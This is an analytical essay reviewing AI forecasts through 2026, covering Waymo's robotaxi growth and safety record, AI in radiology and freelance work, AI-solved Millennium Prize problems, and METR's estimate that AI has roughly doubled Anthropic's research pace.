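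The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with target dates on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought the predictions very pessimistic. He thinks forecasters go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at the same speed.

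Even so, Brooks predicted in 2018 that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks objects that services like this still rely on people behind the scenes. That matters for whether they make a profit, but passengers can already get a ride without a driver.

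### Why driverless service took so long

A driverless car has to handle situations that its engineers may never see in testing. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. The safeguard had worked in smaller power cuts, but that day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked intersections.

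Safety is also slow to prove because fatal crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles it would take. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs enough miles without a fatal crash to bring this chance down to 5%, which means *n* = 3/*r*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total mileage reached about that figure only in mid-2026.

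Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence on them comes sooner. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports the company's own estimate that over 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

Regulators may still restrict a service whose average record is good. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company from running driverless cars on any freeway (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market too. It had already suspended them from May to July for the same kind of error and recalled 3,871 vehicles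 to change their software.

Removing the driver also moves liability to the company, which can lose its whole business over one crash. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024. Cruise had made things worse for itself because, as Brooks notes, it was not entirely open about what had happened.

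Companies also need permission in each place they operate. Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). By late October 2026 the service covered 15 US cities, with 15 more planned (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Tesla runs cars without a safety supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but those cars had driven only 3.3 million miles by October.

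### Has growth sped up or slowed down?

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, or about 16% a month. They then doubled by March 2026, or about 6.5% a month. Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms, but the number of weekly rides added each month rose from about 18,000 to 23,000.

The choice matters for Waymo's target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which it set out in its *2025 year in review* (2025). The table extends the record from late March to the end of December.

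| Method | Weekly rides, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 500,000 |
| Add 23,000 rides a month | 705,000 |
| Waymo's target | 1,000,000 |
| Repeat the average percentage growth since May 2024 | 1,260,000 |

In November Waymo still gave its total as "over half a million". The forecasting company FutureSearch expects the next official figure, due in early 2027, to be about 650,000, with a 10% chance that it will exceed 880,000. FutureSearch thinks the true number is already between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because the fleet's weekly mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

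Mileage is a poor guide to rides, though. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to show that Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% between the second and third quarters while its rides fell by 3%, and that 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard. Rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above April's peak. The freeway suspension accounts for some of the slow summer, and September's rides were still up 50% on a year earlier.

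So growth has slowed since the spring, but we can't tell from the data whether the slowdown will last. Waymo is planning for faster growth. Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the number it had once promised for about 2022. According to recall filings, the fleet grew from 3,871 in June to 4,488 in November, or about 3% a month. Reaching 20,000 on time would take about 12% a month.

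### Radiologists: the task and the job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read medical images better than radiologists. For this forecast about one task to justify his advice about the whole job, radiologists would also have to spend most of their time reading images, hospitals would have to trust software to work alone, and demand for scans could not grow much.

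None of these has held so far. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%. Hinton told Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

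The evidence on the task itself is now much better for Hinton. In a Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, with the software's markings to help them.

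The results appeared in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

The trial shows that hospitals whose radiologists use AI could screen the same number of women with fewer readings, but it did not test whether software can do the reading alone. Even so, the effect on jobs may be small. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI cut all image reading by 44%, it would save about 16% of their total time. If demand for their work grew by 5% a year, that saving would be used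 up in about three and a half years.

Hinton's claim about the task may therefore prove roughly right within his longer limit of ten years, at least for mammograms. A student who followed his advice in 2016 would still have missed a decade of rising demand for radiologists.

### Freelance work

Completing a freelance project is closer to doing a whole job than reading one image is. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects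 that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total by number and 1.2% by value. Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. In its table, two models from September, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

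A no-change forecast from October 2025 would have missed nearly all of this rise. A more careful forecaster could have used the index's second measure, a chess-style Elo rating that counts partial progress. On this scale the freelancers' work scores 1,000, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 441, only 30 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out six months earlier. Extending that trend for thirteen more months gives an automation rate of about 3.5%.

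Both methods fail because a score near zero is little help in predicting how fast it will rise. The history of other benchmarks would have helped more. On both MATH and LAMBADA, the best score had risen from about 7% to about 50% within a year. A forecaster who thought the index might do the same would have given a result of 40% a reasonable chance. The ratio of successes to failures on the index doubled 4.8 times, a faster rise than on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, where it doubled 3.0 times during 2025.

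A higher automation rate can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $200 for a project, and running an agent and checking its work costs $40. The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of *p*, the client saves an average of 200*p* − 40 dollars per project.

| Success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$35 |
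| 21% | $2 |
| 41.3% | $43 |

With these invented costs, trying the agent first becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 20%, and the two September models are barely above that rate. Adoption could therefore jump even if capability had improved smoothly. The calculation assumes that clients notice every failure, and it leaves out the time they lose on failed attempts.

The index is also limited to 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, and it excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the work it leaves out.

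### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly even if its capabilities jump. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the economy greatly, but over decades. They distinguish four steps, of which a better model speeds up only the early ones: the invention of new methods, the development of products, their adoption by individuals, and the reorganisation of firms and institutions around them.

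Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained workers. They add that mistakes have serious consequences in areas such as medicine and driving, so organisations have to test AI in real conditions and expand its use gradually.

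Radiology fits this account well, since AI improved at the task while hospitals kept hiring. Driverless cars fit it less well. Most of the early forecasts failed because the cars could not yet drive safely on their own, which is a delay in capability. Once Waymo had a car that could, its paid rides grew tenfold in under two years, even though approvals and freeway bans slowed the company down, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

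US productivity figures also seem to support them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since 1947. If AI were already replacing a large share of human work, productivity should be growing much faster.

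Smaller effects would be very hard to detect, however. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and AI permanently adds half a point. The average over *n* years has a standard error of 1/√*n* percentage points, so it would take 16 years for the extra half point to equal two standard errors. The latest figure is evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence about whether AI has begun to raise productivity.

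The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that much computer work lacks the obstacles that held back cars and electric motors. A client who replaces a freelancer with an AI agent does not need a permit, new machinery or a redesigned office. The agent takes the same brief and returns the same kind of file, and if the work is bad, the client can throw it away. AI companies' revenue has already grown much faster than their theory would suggest. The freelance market also reacted quickly to a far weaker system. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that within months of ChatGPT's launch, freelancers in the most affected occupations on Upwork were getting 2% fewer jobs and earning 5.2% less a month.

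Those early losses were small, though, and spending on AI does not measure how much useful work it does. The reply is also strongest for self-contained projects, the kind the Remote Labor Index selects. Work that depends on knowing a client, coordinating a team or taking responsibility for mistakes will probably change more slowly. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to take over many small freelance projects within a year or two and still predict little change in national productivity in that time.

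## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

Proving a theorem requires no permits or paying customers, so the obstacles that slowed driverless cars barely apply. Between 8 September and 20 November 2026, AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics and half of a third. All three are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003.

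### What forecasters expected

The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium problems. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less.

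One solution in 25 years implies a 19% chance that anyone would solve another of the problems by the end of 2030. The median expert gave AI almost the same chance. Many of the more skeptical experts cited this record, while those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the question defines AI as having "substantially" assisted if five specialists would agree that its part of the solution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it will not consider until two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed that somebody would therefore have to publish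 a solution by the end of 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline. He put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Other forecasting questions used different definitions. On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) covers only the next problem to be solved, while *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold offered markets on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a version with a 2035 deadline, and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which also requires journal publication. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses Wikipedia's list as of 1 August 2025, and a joint proof counts only if AI did more than 90% of the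 work.

| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% |
| Metaculus | An AI system working independently settles one | August 2025 | 27% before 2030; median August 2035 |
| Manifold | AI solves one of the 129 conjectures before 2027 | August–October 2025 | 18% |
| Manifold | Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | October 2025 | 14% |
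| Metaculus | AI solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 38% |
| Metaculus | Date of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | median December 2059 |
| Metaculus | Date of a solution to the Yang–Mills problem | November 2025 | median May 2052 |
| Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 | February 2026 | 50% |
| Manifold | AI solves one of the 129 conjectures before 2027 | Spring 2026 | 29% |

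If the 31% in the first row is spread evenly over the period, it implies a 9% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by early September 2026. Most of these questions had few forecasters, and only 21 people had given dates for the Riemann hypothesis and the Yang–Mills problem.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a 58% chance, although one solution in 25 years implies only 11% over three years. For a nearer deadline, expecting no change worked as usual. On a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would do so before July 2025, and it did not.

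### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

AI first improved sharply on problems whose answers mathematicians already knew. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, with problems that could take an expert weeks or months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% that November. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, so the ratio of right to wrong answers had doubled at least six times in about seven months. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

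LEAP's experts had forecast AI scores on the three easier tiers. Their median forecast for 2030 was 75%, and Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI had already passed both 75% and 90% by September 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found a flow that "blows up", meaning it stops being smooth. OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

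Human mathematicians were also close. Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress on the problem a few hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog where the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes. Buckmaster had worked on the problem with Levent Alpöge, building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

Two more results followed on 26 October. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time grows exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm takes 2^o(*n*) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*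 (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

The other result was half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, which remains open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof of the first half in November, but wrote in their report that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

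Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, except a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis gives the tightest possible bounds on how many primes there are below a given size. Alpöge writes that the work started from two ideas in a simplified setting, that he found the right analogue for the real problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

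The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein found no errors in his own checks, one of which used a separately written program. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also includes a readable guide to the argument, which is incomplete but runs to 265 pages so far.

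### Why a solved problem may not settle the bet

Nearly all the probabilities in the table were too low as forecasts of mathematical progress, and the median date for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late. But many of the questions depend on how institutions respond to a proof. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the Clay Institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled on 11 September but still listed both it and the Riemann hypothesis as "active" in late November. The institute cannot accept either solution before late 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "No". In that case, the experts' 10% was too high for the question as written, even though AI solved two of the problems.

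The 2030 question is still open. The Clay Institute could accept a solution in 2029 or 2030, but it took seven years to accept Perelman's. According to Solflare's page *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a contract on the exchange Kalshi pays only when the institute awards a prize and normally excludes disproofs. That exclusion could cause a dispute over Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI showed that smooth flows can break down.

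A trader could also be right for the wrong reason. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in 2025. Traders who bet "No" because they thought the problem was too hard for AI were right only because an Anthropic employee proved it first. The Riemann hypothesis is also on the list of 129 conjectures, where traders will have to decide whether Alpöge contributed less than a tenth of the work.

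### Thirty-two problems in six months

Forecasters need more than a few famous cases to measure the pace. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

These figures are enough for a simple test. Fewer than 32 resolutions in 34 years means at most 31, or 0.456 per half-year. If resolutions arrive independently and at a constant rate, the number in any half-year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is

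1 − e^(−0.456) × (1 + 0.456 + 0.456²/2) = 1.1%.

A forecaster who took three resolutions in a half-year as the sign of a break would therefore have had a false alarm about once every 44 years. At an even pace, 32 resolutions in six months is about one every six days, and the third would have arrived in under three weeks. The forecaster would thus have detected the break far sooner with this count than with the methods described earlier for noisy capability scores.

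The calculation's weak point is its assumption of independence. That assumption was reasonable for the older results, since a steady rate of 0.91 a year gives a 38% chance that at least one year in 34 has four or more. But AI results arrive in clusters. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once on 6 October. One advance can also settle several problems on a list. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted a stronger version of it, and Alpöge's method proved both the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation.

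Suppose resolutions had the same average rate but always came in batches of three. The chance of three or more in a half-year would then be the chance of at least one batch, which is 14%, and a false alarm would come about every three and a half years. Counting separate methods or releases would be safer, but it makes detection slower. Some announced results also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers and revised 14 more within a day, so a forecaster should wait for a check before counting a result.

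Ranking the problems afterwards can also bias the comparison. A famous solution prompts many new papers, which move the solved problem up the list if the ranking includes them. Mathematicians also write less about a problem once it has been settled for decades, so a ranking that gives weight to recent papers can leave out problems solved in the 1990s and make the old rate look too low. If the true rate was three times higher, the chance of three or more resolutions in a half-year would be 16%, and the early alarm would mean little. But 32 resolutions would still be implausible at that rate, so these biases weaken the early alarm much more than the conclusion that the pace has changed.

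A list fixed in advance avoids this problem. The Clay Institute chose its seven problems in 2000, and one solution in 26 years implies about a 1 in 1,400 chance of two or more in a single year. One solution is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the highest rate in the 95% confidence interval gives only a 2% chance. This test would not have detected a change until the second solution on 20 November. Manifold's list of 129 conjectures was also fixed before the wave of results, and a longer list is more likely to show a change early.

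Counting also can't show how long the new pace will last. Another 32 resolutions in the next six months would leave 36 of the 100 problems open, while resolving the same share of the remaining 68 would mean about 22 resolutions. The number could be much lower if AI has already solved the easier problems that had accumulated over decades, in which case much of the jump was a one-time gain. However, djbinder found no sign that AI was mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

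### Which warnings came first

The earliest public warning came in January 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland said that the statement influenced his forecast more than anything else and that he was surprised other panellists had not given it more weight. Traders on Manifold gave a 22% chance to *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. Hassabis was off by only about two months, but a rival company solved the problem. One LEAP expert cited the opposite view from the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious.

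Better evidence came from problems that nobody had solved before. Lean's list of milestones for January 2026 includes AI-assisted proofs of several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro later solved another, with a proof that the specialist Jared Lichtman thought exceptionally elegant. In July, *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026) described AI refuting several long-standing conjectures in about a week.

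Traders on Manifold's list of 129 conjectures raised the chance of a solution before 2027 from 18% in autumn 2025 to 29% in spring 2026, and the chance before 2028 from 25% to 42%. These estimates came from only a couple of dozen traders, and the autumn ones made little sense because they gave 17% for a solution before 2026, which left one percentage point for the whole of 2026. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* gave Navier–Stokes a 17% chance of being among the last three and the Riemann hypothesis 58%, so they were right that Navier–Stokes was within easier reach.

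More people should have changed their minds after the June score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Several LEAP panellists had noted in 2025 that AI solved fewer than 10% of these problems. That reason for doubt no longer held once Claude Fable 5 solved 88%, three months before the Navier–Stokes result. Sceptics also argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts a Millennium problem would need. They may have been partly right about how AI works. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results relied heavily on earlier human research, and Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an older argument, though with new ideas. But the sceptics were wrong to think that this would prevent AI from solving such problems.

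In August, even a close observer could have read the evidence on the Riemann hypothesis either way. Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, but called the new result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who examined that result for Anthropic, released his proof about three months later.

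### How LEAP's expectations moved

LEAP's panellists raised their expectations only a little before the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which repeated a mid-2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

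Experts in the same survey forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 1.6 of the expected 1.9 hours of progress, with more than seven months of the year left.

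The published highlights of that survey and the next one include no new forecast for the Millennium problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, which was about risks and closed on 10 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. LEAP's forecasts therefore show how little the panel had changed its estimates before the breakthroughs, but not how it reacted to them.

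## Anthropic in 2026: has progress sped up again?

AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. Steady progress may have gone far enough to make this possible, or progress may have sped up again, as it did across the industry in 2024, this time because AI had begun helping to build its successors. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

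### METR's estimate

METR had access for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

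The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR could date those models by the day most employees got access to them, which helps avoid mistaking a change in the release schedule for faster progress.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
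| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 (hardly any speed-up) to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

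METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. The overall judgment of about 2 also rests on evidence the public cannot see, and the team was not unanimous. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and many of Anthropic's benchmarks for these are nearly saturated.

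METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was the biggest factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year,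 but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that finding or the 80% figure.

### What people had expected

Few forecasters had expected such a large change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project had published forecasts from its model less than three months earlier. Even in the most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was less than 4%, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

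The signs of faster progress were open to doubt. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that if code quality had not changed, the code figure implied that researchers' output had at least doubled, but others at METR disagreed.

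Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a larger figure that Anthropic gave after building its Mythos models. A fourfold gain would mean the AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings or thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

Surveys of staff were also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and wording of one Anthropic survey, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. But in the same review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR reported that this had probably happened.

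### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

A low forecast was also reasonable because even a large gain in researchers' productivity raises the overall pace by much less. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace and concludes that AI may be multiplying research labour by about ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

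Her calculation begins with the assumption that a model's capability depends on two things multiplied together: the compute that went into training it, and the algorithmic improvements, or *compute multipliers*, that get more out of the same compute. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the multipliers have to provide the whole speed-up. If they used to account for a share *s* of progress, and their growth is now *m* times as fast, overall progress doubles when

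(1 − *s*) + *sm* = 2, or *m* = 1 + 1/*s*.

Cotra puts *m* at 2.5–3, which corresponds to a share of two thirds to a half. She widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers find compute multipliers by running experiments, so they need compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a Cobb–Douglas function. Progress then depends on the square root of labour, so multiplying the rate of progress by *m* requires *m*² times as much labour. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore implies a 4- to 9-fold gain in labour.

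Cotra then assumes that ideas become harder to find. In the past, hiring and more compute made up for this. When progress is faster, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she raises her estimate to about ten, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. That is more useful than giving each researcher a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate.

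The same equations can be run for other speed-ups. The table leaves out the last step, the increase for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress from AI | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Gain in labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
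| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |

Under these assumptions, someone who believed in early 2026 that AI had doubled the value of researchers' work should have predicted a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. The third row uses Lifland and colleagues' estimate, based on METR's figures, of how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

The result depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour matters more than compute, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in compute multipliers requires 3.7 times the labour. If labour's exponent is 0.3, it requires 21 times. Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement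 between ten and twelve may be a coincidence.

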